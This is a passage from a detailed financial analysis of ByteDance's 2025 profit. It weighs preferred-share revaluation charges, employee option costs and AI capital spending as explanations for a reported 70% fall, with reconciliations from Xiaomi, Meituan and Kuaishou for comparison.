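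Virtual shares that the company buys back for cash look like cash-settled awards. Grant Thornton puts "phantom shares", which pay staff the cash value of a set number of shares, in that category. But IFRS 2 covers payments based on the value of shares in a company or another company in its group, so ByteDance might have to treat the awards as a long-term bonus if Doubao is only a division. Either way, it would probably record a liability that grows as staff earn the awards and as Doubao's internal value rises.

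Most of the reported activity came too late to affect 2025:

| Date of report or statement | What happened | Possible effect on 2025 profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | ByteDance was piloting the plan | Yes, but for about two months at most |
| 16 April 2026 | Li said that Seed hires receive cash plus ByteDance and Doubao options vesting over four years | Only for people who already held awards in 2025 |
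| May 2026 | Seed staff could take Doubao shares at about $13 | None from new awards |
| August 2026 | ByteDance raised the price to $17.02 and planned larger grants | None |

Li made the April statement while denying a rumour about one researcher's salary, according to Yicai Global (2026). The May reports differ on how staff obtained the shares. Benzinga's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Is Reportedly Offering AI Staff A Sweet Deal* (2026), citing the Financial Times, described an option to buy them. A source in Jiemian's *ByteDance AI staff can opt to receive bonuses in "Doubao shares"* denied that there was a formal subscription and said that staff could take their year-end bonuses as shares.

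Benzinga also reported that the shares had gained nearly 30% since the previous year, which implies a 2025 value of about $10. If some of that gain came before 31 December, ByteDance may have booked a small revaluation for 2025. The later increases belong to 2026. The Standard's *ByteDance hikes Doubao virtual share price nearly 15pc to boost AI talent* put the price at $13.08 in April and $14.85 in June, before the August rise to $17.02. The August changes also let some employees swap up to 30% of their cash salary for Doubao shares. The higher price and the salary swap could make Doubao awards a noticeable cost in 2026, but the pilot began in late 2025, so it can explain very little of that year's fall in profit.

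### Where the cost appears in the accounts

Unlike the preferred-share charge, option costs normally reduce operating profit, because companies book them with other staff costs. The Irish Times' *TikTok's Irish arm posts pretax profit of €125m* (2025) reported that TikTok's Irish company had 2024 staff costs of about $246m, including $9.7m of share-based payments, or about 4%. The proportion could be much higher among AI researchers than at the Irish company, which handles content moderation and sales support.

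Employee share awards have affected the whole group's operating profit before. ByteDance went from an operating profit of $684m in 2019 to an operating loss of $2.1bn in 2020, although its revenue more than doubled. A source quoted in the South China Morning Post's *TikTok-owner ByteDance sees revenue more than double but listing plans remain uncertain* attributed the loss to the company giving employees more shares ahead of a planned listing.

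A surge in option costs in 2025 should therefore have reduced ByteDance's operating margin as well as its net profit. Yet Li did not mention option costs when he explained why the margin fell, although a surge would have helped explain it. Option costs may not have risen enough to make much difference, unless the margin he cited already excluded them.

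## What was ByteDance's 2025 profit without these items?

Li never gave a number. The closest published figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2026 that ByteDance made a net profit of $42bn in 2025 on revenue of about $200bn. That profit was up 27% from 2024, which fits Li's claim that profit grew excluding preferred-share and option costs. But Dong, who summarized the report in detail, does not say whether the $42bn is before or after those costs, so matching it to Li's measure is an inference.

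If the inference is right, the two items probably reduced ByteDance's 2025 profit by more than $30bn. The 2021 charge was more than twice as large, at $75.6bn, and ByteDance's valuation rose enough in 2025 to produce a reduction of that size.

### The published figures

The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* mentions the $42bn only in passing. The article is about the company's 2026 results and relies on three people familiar with them. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's summary, *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%*, repeats the figure and also calls it simply net profit.

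| Published | Source | Figure | Apparent measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2026 | The Information, as index.vn relays it | $33bn for 2024 | Net profit, in the same series as the $42bn |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg | About $40bn for the first nine months of 2025, and roughly $50bn expected for the year | Net income, exclusions not stated |
| April 2026 | Lv | About $9bn for 2025 | An estimate that applies the 70% fall to $33bn |
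| April 2026 | South China Morning Post, as index.vn relays it | About $10bn for 2025 | The same estimate |
| September 2026 | The Information | $42bn for 2025 | Net profit, probably before preferred-share charges |

Lv and the South China Morning Post each started from $33bn for 2024 and applied the reported fall, so the $9bn and $10bn figures are calculations rather than leaked numbers. A fall of exactly 70% gives $9.9bn, and "more than 70%" gives less.

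The weak point in both estimates is the 2024 profit figure of $33bn. The South China Morning Post took it from The Information, whose later figures imply the same base, since $42bn divided by 1.27 is $33bn. The $33bn therefore belongs to a series in which profit rose in 2025. The 70% fall came from other sources and, if it is correct, belongs to a different series with its own 2024 figure. That figure may be lower than $33bn, so ByteDance's 2025 net profit under IFRS could be well below $9bn.

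### Two measures or a mistake?

The two sets of sources differ on profit by a factor of at least four, but they roughly agree on revenue, which makes it less likely that one set is simply wrong. A source with bad information about ByteDance would probably get the revenue wrong too. The Information reported 2025 revenue of about $200bn, up 29%, which implies about $155bn for 2024. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives the same 2024 figure. The growth rates in the April reports imply an increase of about 27%, which would put 2025 revenue at $198bn. Both sets of sources also say that the overseas share of revenue rose from 25% to around 30%.

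Sacra's revenue estimate for 2025 is lower, at $186bn, but it looks like a mistake. Sacra assumes that total revenue grew by roughly 20%, which was the growth rate in China alone, while also reporting that overseas revenue grew by nearly 50%.

The gap between the two profit figures also fits Li's reply. He said profit grew without the two items, and The Information's profit figures grew too, with a net margin of about 21% in both years. With a profit of $9.9bn, the 2025 margin would have been 5%.

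The Information's sources could still have used more than one measure. Their $42bn figure could be profit before both items, which would make it the adjusted profit Li had in mind. It could also be profit after option costs but before fair-value charges on preferred shares, which is roughly what US GAAP would normally produce. In that case, Li's adjusted profit was higher than $42bn by the amount ByteDance expensed for options. The calculations below use $42bn for 2025 and $33bn for 2024 as adjusted profit because no better figures exist.

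### $40bn in nine months, $42bn in twelve

Bloomberg's figures are hard to reconcile with The Information's, even though both outlets reported a good year. If ByteDance made $40bn in the first three quarters and $42bn in the full year, it made only $2bn in the fourth quarter, compared with an average of over $13bn in the earlier quarters.

A fourth quarter that weak is possible. Bloomberg's sources said ByteDance had already beaten its internal target for the year, so managers had room to spend, and companies often book bonuses and write-downs at year end. But when Bloomberg published on 19 December, its sources still expected about $10bn for the quarter. If the quarter was that weak, they missed a shortfall of $8bn with less than two weeks of the year left.

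The Information's first-half figures suggest that it and Bloomberg measured profit differently. The Information reported a profit of $20bn for the first half of 2026, down by a single-digit percentage, which implies $20bn to $22bn for the first half of 2025. To reach $40bn by the end of September 2025, ByteDance would have needed to earn $18bn to $20bn in the third quarter, almost as much as in the previous two quarters combined. Its profit would then have fallen to $2bn in the fourth quarter. It is simpler to suppose that ByteDance earned about $21bn in each half of 2025 on The Information's measure, and that Bloomberg's "net income" excluded some costs that The Information's "net profit" included. These may have been option costs, but neither report confirms that.

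Sacra tries to reconcile Bloomberg's nine-month figure with the 70% fall by concluding that a surge of AI investment late in the year reversed the earlier profits. That explanation does not work if both figures use the same measure and 2024 profit was $33bn. A profit of $40bn after nine months and less than $10bn after twelve would mean a fourth-quarter loss of over $30bn. According to Sacra, ByteDance's revenue was about $43bn in the first quarter and $48bn in the second. If the year's total was $200bn, that leaves roughly $109bn for the second half, or about $55bn a quarter, so the company would have needed costs of about $85bn to lose $30bn in one quarter. Li said that the operating margin fell in the second half, but Caixin reports him saying that it only "dipped slightly".

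A fair-value charge could produce a loss like that. If ByteDance revalued the preferred shares in its internal accounts only at year end, the whole charge would have fallen in the fourth quarter, leaving the nine-month profit unaffected. Bloomberg's sources could then have been right about the first nine months but wrong about the full year because they didn't expect the charge.

### What Li's claim requires

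If "reported profit" means net profit under IFRS, Li's account comes down to one equation:

reported profit = adjusted profit − preferred-share and option costs

When adjusted profit rises and reported profit falls, the costs must grow by enough to cover both changes:

growth in costs = growth in adjusted profit + fall in reported profit

On the figures above, adjusted profit grew by $9bn, from $33bn to $42bn, while reported profit fell by more than 70% of its 2024 level. If reported profit was $33bn in 2024, the excluded costs must have grown by more than 0.7 × $33bn + $9bn, or about $32bn. If it was $20bn, they must have grown by more than $14bn + $9bn = $23bn. The base matters because Li's explanation would have less cost growth to account for with the lower one. The table adds a third possible base of $10bn. The calculations in the table assume that the costs are net of any tax effect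 and that nothing else separates the two measures of profit.

| $bn | 2024 reported profit of 33 | 2024 reported profit of 20 | 2024 reported profit of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reported profit, 2025 | under 9.9 | under 6 | under 3 |
| Preferred-share and option costs, 2024 | 0 | 13 | 23 |
| Preferred-share and option costs, 2025 | over 32 | over 36 | over 39 |
| Growth in those costs | over 32 | over 23 | over 16 |

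The estimated growth in excluded costs varies by a factor of two, but their estimated 2025 level varies much less because reported profit that year was small relative to adjusted profit in every case. If adjusted profit was $42bn and reported profit was between zero and $9.9bn, the excluded costs were between $32bn and $42bn.

The $33bn base is the least likely of the three if $33bn was also ByteDance's adjusted profit, because the two items would then have had to cancel out in 2024. Option costs are always an expense for a company that pays so many people in shares, so ByteDance would have needed an equal gain on its preferred shares.

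A gain in 2024 is possible, since Sacra reports that ByteDance's valuation in private trades fell from $230bn in September 2024 to $215bn in January 2025. But the price ByteDance paid for its own shares rose from $160 in November 2023 to $189.90 in March 2025. If its accountants gave more weight to those prices, the company booked a charge in 2024 as well, and its reported profit that year was below $33bn.

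### Could the preferred shares have produced such a charge?

ByteDance's valuation depends heavily on who is paying. The company sets the price in its buybacks, while outside investors negotiate their own.

| Date | Transaction | Price per share | Implied valuation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| About March 2024 | Buyback | $171 | not reported |
| March 2025 | Buyback | $189.90 | $312bn to $315bn |
| August 2025 | Staff buyback | $200.41 | over $330bn |
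| November 2025 | Sale of a block of shares between investors | not reported | $480bn |
| February 2026 | Share sale by the investment firm General Atlantic | not reported | $550bn |
| November 2026 | Buyback from investors | $241.35 | about $400bn |

The prices for 2024 and 2025 come from Sacra, a secondary source, but news reports support the August buyback. DoNews reported the valuation of over $330bn on 27 August 2025, and *字节跳动4000亿估值回购*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, gives the same price of $200.41. The article is also the source for General Atlantic's sale. The Information first reported the latest buyback in *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*. Dividing valuation by price gives about 1.65bn shares for each of the last three buybacks, so the March 2025 figures are at least consistent with the others.

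The $480bn sale has less support. Sacra says that Capital Today, an investment firm, bought the block at auction from Bank of China Group Investment. 钛媒体 writes that some trades in November 2025 valued ByteDance below $400bn, so other investors apparently paid a good deal less that month. Large shareholders' valuations were in between. Sacra reports that SoftBank valued ByteDance above $400bn, Fidelity above $410bn and T. Rowe Price above $450bn. These figures are useful because the investors estimated them for their own books.

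The March 2025 buyback is the closest company-set price to the start of the year. If ByteDance was worth $315bn then and $480bn at the end of the year, its value rose by $165bn, and preferred shareholders would have needed to own 19% to 22% of the company to produce a charge of $32bn to $36bn. If it ended the year at Fidelity's $410bn valuation instead, its value rose by $95bn and they would have needed 34% to 38%. If it ended the year at the August buyback price, its value rose by about $17bn, which is too little for a $32bn charge even if preferred shareholders owned the whole company.

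Preferred shareholders probably own more than 22%. According to Sacra, international investors own 60%, founders and Chinese investors 20%, and employees 20%. Sacra does not say who holds the preferred shares, but outside investors normally do, and the 2021 charge also suggested that preferred shareholders owned about 60%.

A 60% stake creates the opposite problem, a charge that is too large. If ByteDance had valued itself at $480bn, the charge would have been 60% of $165bn, or $99bn, and it would have reported a loss of about $57bn. Fidelity's valuation would have produced a charge of $57bn and a loss of $15bn. Nobody has reported that ByteDance made a loss in 2025. So if preferred shareholders own 60%, ByteDance must have used a year-end valuation well below what some investors were paying. With that stake, a charge of $32bn to $42bn fits a valuation of roughly $370bn to $385bn.

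That range is believable because a valuer has good reasons not to use the price from a single auction. The buyer may have paid extra for shares that seldom come up for sale, and the block may have carried different rights from the preferred shares. 钛媒体 argues that ByteDance keeps its buyback price below the private market price to manage shareholders' expectations. If so, the buyback price is probably too low to be a fair value, and a figure between it and the auction price would be reasonable.

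### How a few dollars a share change the answer

The 2025 charge must also have been much bigger than the one in 2024. In a rough model where preferred shareholders own 60% of 1.65bn shares, or about 1bn, each $1 rise in the share price reduces ByteDance's reported profit by about $1bn.

Linear interpolation between the known buyback prices gives a share price of about $164 at the end of 2023, $186 at the end of 2024 and $212 at the end of 2025. The last column instead uses an assumed $225 for the end of 2025. The model leaves out option costs and values each preferred share at the buyback price.

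| | 2024 | 2025, using buyback prices | 2025, ending at $225 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share value at start of year | $164 | $186 | $186 |
| Share value at end of year | $186 | $212 | $225 |
| Charge on 1bn preferred shares | $22bn | $26bn | $39bn |
| Adjusted profit | $33bn | $42bn | $42bn |
| Reported profit | $11bn | $16bn | $3bn |
| Change from 2024 | – | +45% | −73% |

Li's explanation fails if it relies on buyback prices alone. At those prices, the charge is large in both years but grows by only $4bn, so reported profit rises. For profit to fall by more than 70%, ByteDance's accountants would have had to value the shares at about $225, or option costs would have had to rise by many billions of dollars.

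A value of $225 a share is plausible. It implies a valuation of about $371bn, which is below all the investor valuations that Sacra lists for late 2025, and it is less than the $241.35 that ByteDance offered in November 2026. Two honest valuers could easily disagree by the 6% that separates $212 from $225, yet that difference turns a 45% rise in reported profit into a 73% fall. So if the preferred shares really do work this way, the 70% figure is very weak evidence of how ByteDance's business performed.

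Some new evidence suggests that they do. The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026) reports that ByteDance must either go public or let external shareholders sell back their entire stakes by a deadline that it wants to postpone to December 2030. Ζαφειροπούλου (2026), in *Στα 400 δισ. δολάρια η αποτίμηση της ByteDance*, a Greek report that draws on Bloomberg, describes this as a four-year extension, so the existing deadline is in December 2026. Under IAS 32, a share with a conditional sell-back right like this one is normally a liability.

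The reports do not say what price ByteDance would have to pay, or whether the right covers all outside shareholders or only those with preferred shares. ByteDance has also not disclosed how many preferred shares remain after years of buybacks, how it valued them at the end of 2024 and 2025, or what it spent on options in either year. The number of preferred shares and the two year-end values would replace most of the model's assumptions.

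## How much of the drop can AI spending explain?

AI spending probably reduced ByteDance's profit by a few billion dollars in the second half of 2025, a small part of the reported fall. If net profit in 2024 was $33bn, a 70% drop is more than $23bn. Chips and data centres cannot account for much of that, because ByteDance deducts their cost from profit over several years. Salaries and rented computing reduce profit immediately, but spending on them would have had to rise enormously in about six months to explain the rest.

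### The case for AI spending

People who blamed AI for the profit drop pointed to heavy spending in the second half of 2025. Lv's source called investment in computing power "an important ticket to the endgame of AI" and mentioned rising computing expenses and the pressure to keep talented staff. On this view, ByteDance knowingly gave up profit in 2025 to avoid falling behind.

Parts of this account are well supported. ByteDance's capital expenditure on AI (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres) was 80bn yuan in 2024, according to 丁's *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (2026). It rose to about 150bn yuan ($21bn) in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). Li also conceded that investment in new businesses had reduced the operating margin. But a company can nearly double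 its capital expenditure without losing most of its profit that year.

### How the price of a chip reaches profit

When a company buys a chip for $20,000, it records the chip as an asset, then deducts part of the price from profit in each year it expects to use the chip. This yearly charge, called depreciation, starts when the chip is ready for use, so chips sitting in a warehouse do not reduce profit this way.

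Companies normally deduct staff pay, electricity, advertising and cloud-computing bills from profit in full in the period they relate to. Under IFRS they do the same with research costs, but they must spread the cost of developing a product over time if they can show, among other things, that it is feasible and likely to bring in money.

Rajan, citing the South China Morning Post in a Reuters report, put ByteDance's 2025 spending on Nvidia's AI chips at roughly 85bn yuan. If ByteDance spreads that cost evenly over five years of use, the annual expense is 85bn ÷ 5 = 17bn yuan, or about $2.4bn at 7 yuan to the dollar. The 2025 expense would have been lower because ByteDance did not have all the chips on 1 January.

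The table applies the same method to two estimates of total capital expenditure. The higher estimate comes from Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026), which described spending of up to $70bn as more than double the 2025 amount, implying that ByteDance spent less than $35bn in 2025.

| Spending in 2025 | Amount | Depreciation in a full year | Charge in 2025 if bought evenly over the year | Charge in 2025 if bought evenly over the second half |
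|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia chips | $12.1bn | $2.4bn | $1.2bn | $0.6bn |
| All capital expenditure, lower estimate | $21.4bn | $4.3bn | $2.1bn | $1.1bn |
| All capital expenditure, upper limit | $35bn | $7.0bn | $3.5bn | $1.8bn |

If the spending came late in the year, as the AI explanation has it, the effect of depreciation on 2025 profit was smaller.

Equipment bought in 2024 also matters, because ByteDance would have charged only part of a year's depreciation on it in 2024 and a full year's in 2025. If purchases were spread evenly through each year, the 80bn yuan spent in 2024 and the 150bn yuan spent in 2025 would have raised depreciation by about 23bn yuan ($3.3bn), a seventh of a $23bn fall.

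ByteDance may write off its chips faster. Over three years instead of five, the increase would be about $5.5bn. Even if ByteDance had charged the entire 150bn yuan ($21bn) against 2025 profit, the charge would have been smaller than the fall. Writing down equipment it could no longer use would also bring the cost forward, but none of the reports mentions a write-down.

Someone may have attached the 85bn yuan chip figure to the wrong year. DIGITIMES's *ByteDance reportedly to increase 2026 capex with major focus on AI chips* gives it as the Financial Times's figure for AI processors in 2026. The error would make little difference here, because the estimates of total capital expenditure include the chips.

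Capital expenditure at Tencent, a listed Chinese rival, rose 527% to 81.4bn yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to a headline in 第一财经's *美团：第三季度收入1156亿元，同比增长21.6%* (2026). Its operating profit fell 7% to 59.1bn yuan, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent Revenue Climbs 8% as Third-Quarter Operating Profit Drops 7%* (2026). Capital expenditure therefore rose by about 68bn yuan, while operating profit fell by only about 4.5bn yuan.

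Growth in Tencent's other businesses offset part of its AI costs. Without its AI products, its adjusted operating profit would have risen 8%, according to 第一财经. Its adjusted net profit, which includes those products, fell 6% (谢, 2026, *从最新季报看互联网大厂AI转型现状*). AI noticeably reduced Tencent's profit, but by far less than 70%.

### How large would the immediate costs have to be?

Because depreciation contributes so little, the AI explanation depends on costs that are expensed immediately. Those costs would have had to rise by more than profit fell, because ByteDance's revenue was growing quickly. At the 2024 net margin of about 21%, revenue of $200bn would have produced a profit of roughly $42bn. A profit below $9.9bn therefore implies at least $32bn of additional costs. Depreciation accounts for about $3bn of that, leaving $29bn. The actual amount is probably higher, since extra costs usually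 reduce a company's tax bill.

If most of the increase came in the second half, as the sources said, it would have consumed more than a quarter of ByteDance's revenue for those six months. If ByteDance had spent the whole $29bn renting chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, it could have kept 3.3m of them running day and night for half a year. By comparison, The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* gives a price of about $20,000 for an Nvidia H200 chip. At that price, the reported $12bn budget for Nvidia chips would have bought about 600,000.

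The Standard also mentions billions of dollars that ByteDance spent on leasing overseas, presumably for data centres or computing power. Leasing is the most likely source of immediate AI costs, because a company records the cost of rented equipment over the period of use, which may be much shorter than the five years assumed for a chip it owns. But to explain the drop, the spending would have to be in the tens of billions of dollars and new in 2025.

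Staff costs are an even less likely explanation. ByteDance could have paid 29,000 AI researchers $1m each with the same money. It does not publish its research spending, so this argument alone does not rule out a very large increase. The half-year results are a better test, because a surge of that size would have severely reduced profit in the second half.

### The two halves of 2025

Nobody has published ByteDance's profit for each half of 2025, but it can be estimated from the results for early 2026. According to Dong's summary of The Information's report, revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $120bn, up around 30%.

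Revenue for the first half of 2025 was therefore $120bn ÷ 1.30 = $92bn, close to the $91bn implied by Sacra's quarterly figures. Subtracting $92bn from the year's $200bn leaves $108bn for the second half.

Profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20bn in the first half of 2026. A fall of 1% implies a profit of 20 ÷ 0.99 = $20.2bn in the first half of 2025, and a fall of 9% implies 20 ÷ 0.91 = $22.0bn. Subtracting these from the full-year profit of $42bn leaves $21.8bn and $20.0bn respectively for the second half of 2025.

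| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $92bn | $108bn | $120bn |
| Net profit, if it then fell 1% | $20.2bn | $21.8bn | $20bn |
| Net margin | 21.9% | 20.2% | 16.7% |
| Net profit, if it then fell 9% | $22.0bn | $20.0bn | $20bn |
| Net margin | 23.8% | 18.6% | 16.7% |

Based on rounded figures, the net margin fell from about 22–24% in the first half of 2025 to about 19–20% in the second, a drop of 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. But the $20bn could be anywhere from $19.5bn to $20.5bn and the $42bn anywhere from $41.5bn to $42.5bn, which widens the range to between almost nothing and nearly 7 points. The revenue figures are also rounded, so the margin may not have fallen at all.

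This fits Li's statement that the operating margin "dipped slightly", as Caixin translated it, although 5 points would be more than a slight drop. The comparison is indirect because these are net margins and Li was talking about the operating margin. He may also have been comparing the second half with the same months of 2024, for which no half-year profit is available.

The estimate is much harder to reconcile with the claim that AI spending caused a 70% fall. The Information's "net profit" may leave out some costs, but it should subtract the depreciation of AI chips, the rent for computing and the cash salaries of researchers. For the year's profit to be $9.9bn on this measure, ByteDance would have had to lose $10bn to $12bn in the second half. The figures instead imply a profit of at least $20bn. The measure could omit one AI cost: if it excludes option costs, it also excludes what ByteDance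 paid its AI researchers in shares.

If ByteDance had kept its first-half margin in the second half of 2025, it would have earned roughly $2bn to $6bn more than it did. This is a fair estimate of the profit it lost to everything that went wrong in those months, including AI spending. The top of that range is about a quarter of the $23bn fall in profit. The estimate could be too low if AI costs were already rising in the first half, or if other parts of the business became more profitable.

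AI spending would explain a larger share of the drop if ByteDance's 2024 profit under IFRS was well below $33bn. If it was $10bn, for example, a 70% fall would be $7bn, and AI costs of $6bn would appear to explain most of it. But profit on The Information's measure rose even after AI costs, so those costs could not have caused the fall on their own.

In late May 2026, five weeks after the reports of a collapse, Bloomberg's sources still said that ByteDance had earned roughly $50bn in 2025 and that this profit would fund much of its capital spending in 2026. A non-cash fair-value charge would not prevent this, but if salaries and computing bills had used up the profit, the money would not have been available.

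### Slower growth in Douyin e-commerce

Li also attributed the lower margin to slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce. Slower growth often reduces a company's margin when it has hired staff and planned its marketing for a bigger business. Merchants' fees and advertising bring in revenue at little extra cost, so most of any shortfall in that revenue would come out of ByteDance's profit.

A shortfall of less than 4% of revenue could explain nearly the whole dip in net margin in the second half of 2025, without any increase in AI costs. At the middle of the estimated range, the margin fell from 22.8% in the first half to 19.5% in the second. If Douyin's e-commerce had brought in $4bn more revenue in the second half at no extra cost, the margin would have been 22.3%, ignoring tax. There is no published figure for the actual shortfall, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the $2bn to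 $6bn was due to AI.

The slowdown seems to have become much worse after 2025. In September 2026, a columnist on Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, estimated that the value of goods sold through ByteDance's Chinese e-commerce business grew nearly 30% in 2025 but only about 15% in the first half of 2026. The columnist also wrote that ByteDance had recently cut its full-year target. These estimates come from one writer and rely partly on media reports, but they support Li's account that growth slowed. Slower e-commerce growth is therefore a competing explanation for the weaker results of 2026.

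### AI costs in 2026

The effect of AI spending is easier to see in ByteDance's results for the first half of 2026, the latest period for which results have leaked. ByteDance's net margin fell to about 16.7%, 5 to 7 percentage points lower than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), a Chinese report on The Information's figures. At the old margin, ByteDance would have earned $26bn to $29bn in those six months, $6bn to $9bn more than the $20bn it did earn. This comparison is fairer than the one between the two halves of 2025 because it covers the same months of each year.

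凤凰网科技 gives margins of 26% for 2023 and 21% for 2024. The margin stayed at about 21% in 2025, the year AI spending was blamed for the drop in ByteDance's profit, and fell again in early 2026.

Depreciation should reduce profit more in 2026, because the equipment ByteDance bought during 2025 will be in use all year and the company is buying more. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that the company had raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from 160bn yuan to more than 200bn yuan, or about $30bn, partly because memory chips had become more expensive. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was discussing as much as $70bn. 丁 adds that AI spending could reach $100bn in 2027 if business conditions stay favourable.

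If ByteDance depreciates its equipment over five years and spreads its purchases evenly, a $30bn budget would raise depreciation by about $5bn in 2026, and a $70bn budget would raise it by about $9bn. Only $2bn to $3bn of the increase would fall in the first half. The other $3bn to $7bn of the profit drop must have other causes, such as rented computing, research staff or the e-commerce slowdown. ByteDance also restructured TikTok's American business in January 2026. According to KrASIA, a business news site that published an English version of 36Kr's report, the company expected the new data-security joint venture there to reduce its margin.

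AI spending explains more of the fall in profit in 2026 than in 2025, but profit fell by less than 10% in 2026 on The Information's measure. If AI spending had cut ByteDance's profit by 70% in 2025, the much larger budget in 2026 should have caused heavy losses.

ByteDance's lenders do not seem to have thought the company was in trouble either. 丁 reports that ByteDance first sought $20bn but raised the amount to $29.6bn because banks were so keen to take part. The loan runs for three years, with a possible extension to five, and is mainly for general corporate purposes, so it may not all go to AI. The banks had not signed it by 3 September 2026, but Dong later described it as complete.

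The interest rate starts at 0.68 percentage points above a standard dollar benchmark, compared with 0.85 points on ByteDance's previous offshore loan. Banks usually study a borrower's accounts before lending this much, and they would be unlikely to offer cheaper credit to a business whose underlying profit had just collapsed. But they also had another reason to offer good terms, because Asia's loan market had just had its weakest first half in 16 years.

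## Where else has this accounting changed a technology firm's reported profit?

ByteDance has not published the figures behind Li's explanation, but three other Chinese technology companies, Xiaomi, Meituan and Kuaishou, have published theirs. All three reported under IFRS, booked very large charges on their preferred shares before listing in Hong Kong, and released reconciliations that let anyone check the arithmetic. At Meituan and Kuaishou, the charge made up about nine-tenths of the net loss in each company's worst year. At Xiaomi, it turned a profitable year into a loss of 43.9bn yuan.

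### Xiaomi, Meituan and Kuaishou

Xiaomi makes smartphones and household devices, and Meituan delivers food and sells other local services. The figures below come from Xiaomi's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2018*, Meituan's *Announcement of the Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2018* (published under its former name, Meituan Dianping) and Kuaishou's *Announcement of the Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2021*. In each row, the reported net result plus the next three columns equals the adjusted result.

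| bn yuan | Reported net result | Preferred-share charge | Option costs | Other items | Adjusted result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Xiaomi, 2017 | −43.9 | +54.1 | +0.9 | −5.7 | 5.4 |
| Meituan, 2018 | −115.5 | +104.6 | +1.9 | +0.5 | −8.5 |
| Kuaishou, 2020 | −116.6 | +106.8 | +1.8 | +0.1 | −7.9 |
| Kuaishou, 2021 | −78.1 | +51.3 | +7.8 | +0.1 | −18.9 |

All three companies booked the charge outside operating profit, as ByteDance apparently did in 2021. In 2017, for example, Xiaomi reported an operating profit of 12.2bn yuan but a huge net loss.

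Meituan reported a loss of 115.5bn yuan in 2018, but its operations used only 9.2bn yuan of cash, which shows how little the revaluation charge had to do with money leaving the company. Under IFRS 9, Meituan had to exclude from profit the part of the revaluation that came from its own credit risk, but that part was only 186m yuan, less than 0.2% of the charge.

Xiaomi's "other items" are mostly gains on its investments, which included preferred shares in other companies. When a start-up becomes more valuable, it can book a loss on its preferred shares while the investor that owns them books a gain. In 2017 Xiaomi booked both a loss on its own preferred shares and gains on its investments. It removed both from its adjusted profit, and removing the gains lowered that figure by 5.7bn yuan.

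### Kuaishou's reconciliation, line by line

Kuaishou is the most useful comparison for ByteDance because its short-video business competes directly with Douyin. Its 2021 reconciliation starts with a reported net loss of 78.1bn yuan.

The first adjustment adds back 7.8bn yuan of share-based pay, which reduces the loss to 70.2bn yuan. Kuaishou had deducted this expense in its operating result, where it was included with other staff costs. The expense was more than four times the previous year's 1.8bn yuan.

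The next adjustment adds back the 51.3bn yuan charge on convertible redeemable preferred shares, which reduces the loss to 19.0bn yuan. The last adds back 0.1bn yuan of net losses on investments, leaving an adjusted net loss of 18.9bn yuan.

Even without these items, Kuaishou spent more than it earned. Its gross profit (revenue less the direct costs of providing the service) rose by 10.2bn yuan in 2021, but selling and marketing expenses rose by 17.6bn yuan and research and development expenses by 8.4bn yuan.

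Kuaishou's reported loss shrank by 33% in 2021 while its adjusted loss grew by 140%, so the business would have seemed to be recovering to anyone who looked only at the net result. If Li is right, the reverse happened at ByteDance, where a drop in net profit hid an improvement in the adjusted result.

### What happened to the charge after each listing?

The preferred shares of all three companies converted into ordinary shares when they listed, and the charge then disappeared from their results.

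| | Listed | Charge or gain in the listing year | Charge in the fourth quarter of that year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Xiaomi | July 2018 | 12.5bn yuan gain | none |
| Meituan | September 2018 | 104.6bn yuan charge | none |
| Kuaishou | February 2021 | 51.3bn yuan charge | none |

Kuaishou booked its entire 2021 charge in the few weeks between 1 January and the listing. The charge for the last quarter of 2020 had been only 17.7bn yuan. Kuaishou attributes the change in its valuation to the offering price, which had replaced its own estimate of the shares' value.

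Meituan's charge rose from 15.1bn yuan in 2017 to 104.6bn yuan in 2018 for the same reason. It carried its preferred shares at 101.4bn yuan at the end of 2017, so the offering price implied that they had roughly doubled in value. Conversion, helped by the new money Meituan raised, took its equity from minus 40.5bn yuan to plus 86.5bn yuan in a year. Its accumulated losses still rose from 50.4bn to 166.0bn yuan, because conversion does not reverse past charges.

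Xiaomi's listing raised its reported profit instead. The company booked a charge of about 10bn yuan in the first quarter of 2018 and a gain of 22.5bn yuan in the second. Xiaomi attributes the gain for the year to a revaluation based on the offering price, which must have been lower than the value it had been using. Investors were less enthusiastic than Xiaomi's accountants had expected, which partly explains its reported net profit of 13.5bn yuan.

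These listings tested the companies' private valuations, and all three changed a lot. ByteDance has never listed, so its valuation hasn't been tested this way. Its rivals' experience suggests that an estimate made in good faith can be wrong by more than a year's profit.

### A share award that cut operating profit by 90%

A surge in option costs also cut Xiaomi's reported profit in 2018. Its operating profit fell 90%, from 12.2bn to 1.2bn yuan, even though revenue grew 53%. A single share award in the second quarter cost 9.9bn yuan and explains most of the fall. Without it, operating profit would have been about 11.1bn yuan, down 9%.

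So option costs alone can cause a drop in reported profit as bad as ByteDance's. But Xiaomi's award also cut its operating margin sharply, while Li said that ByteDance's had only dipped. Unless his margin figure excluded option costs, an award like Xiaomi's does not explain ByteDance's profit drop.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

The Chinese AI model developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026, respectively. Both made large losses in 2025. The cost of training models explains most of Zhipu's loss, but not most of MiniMax's.

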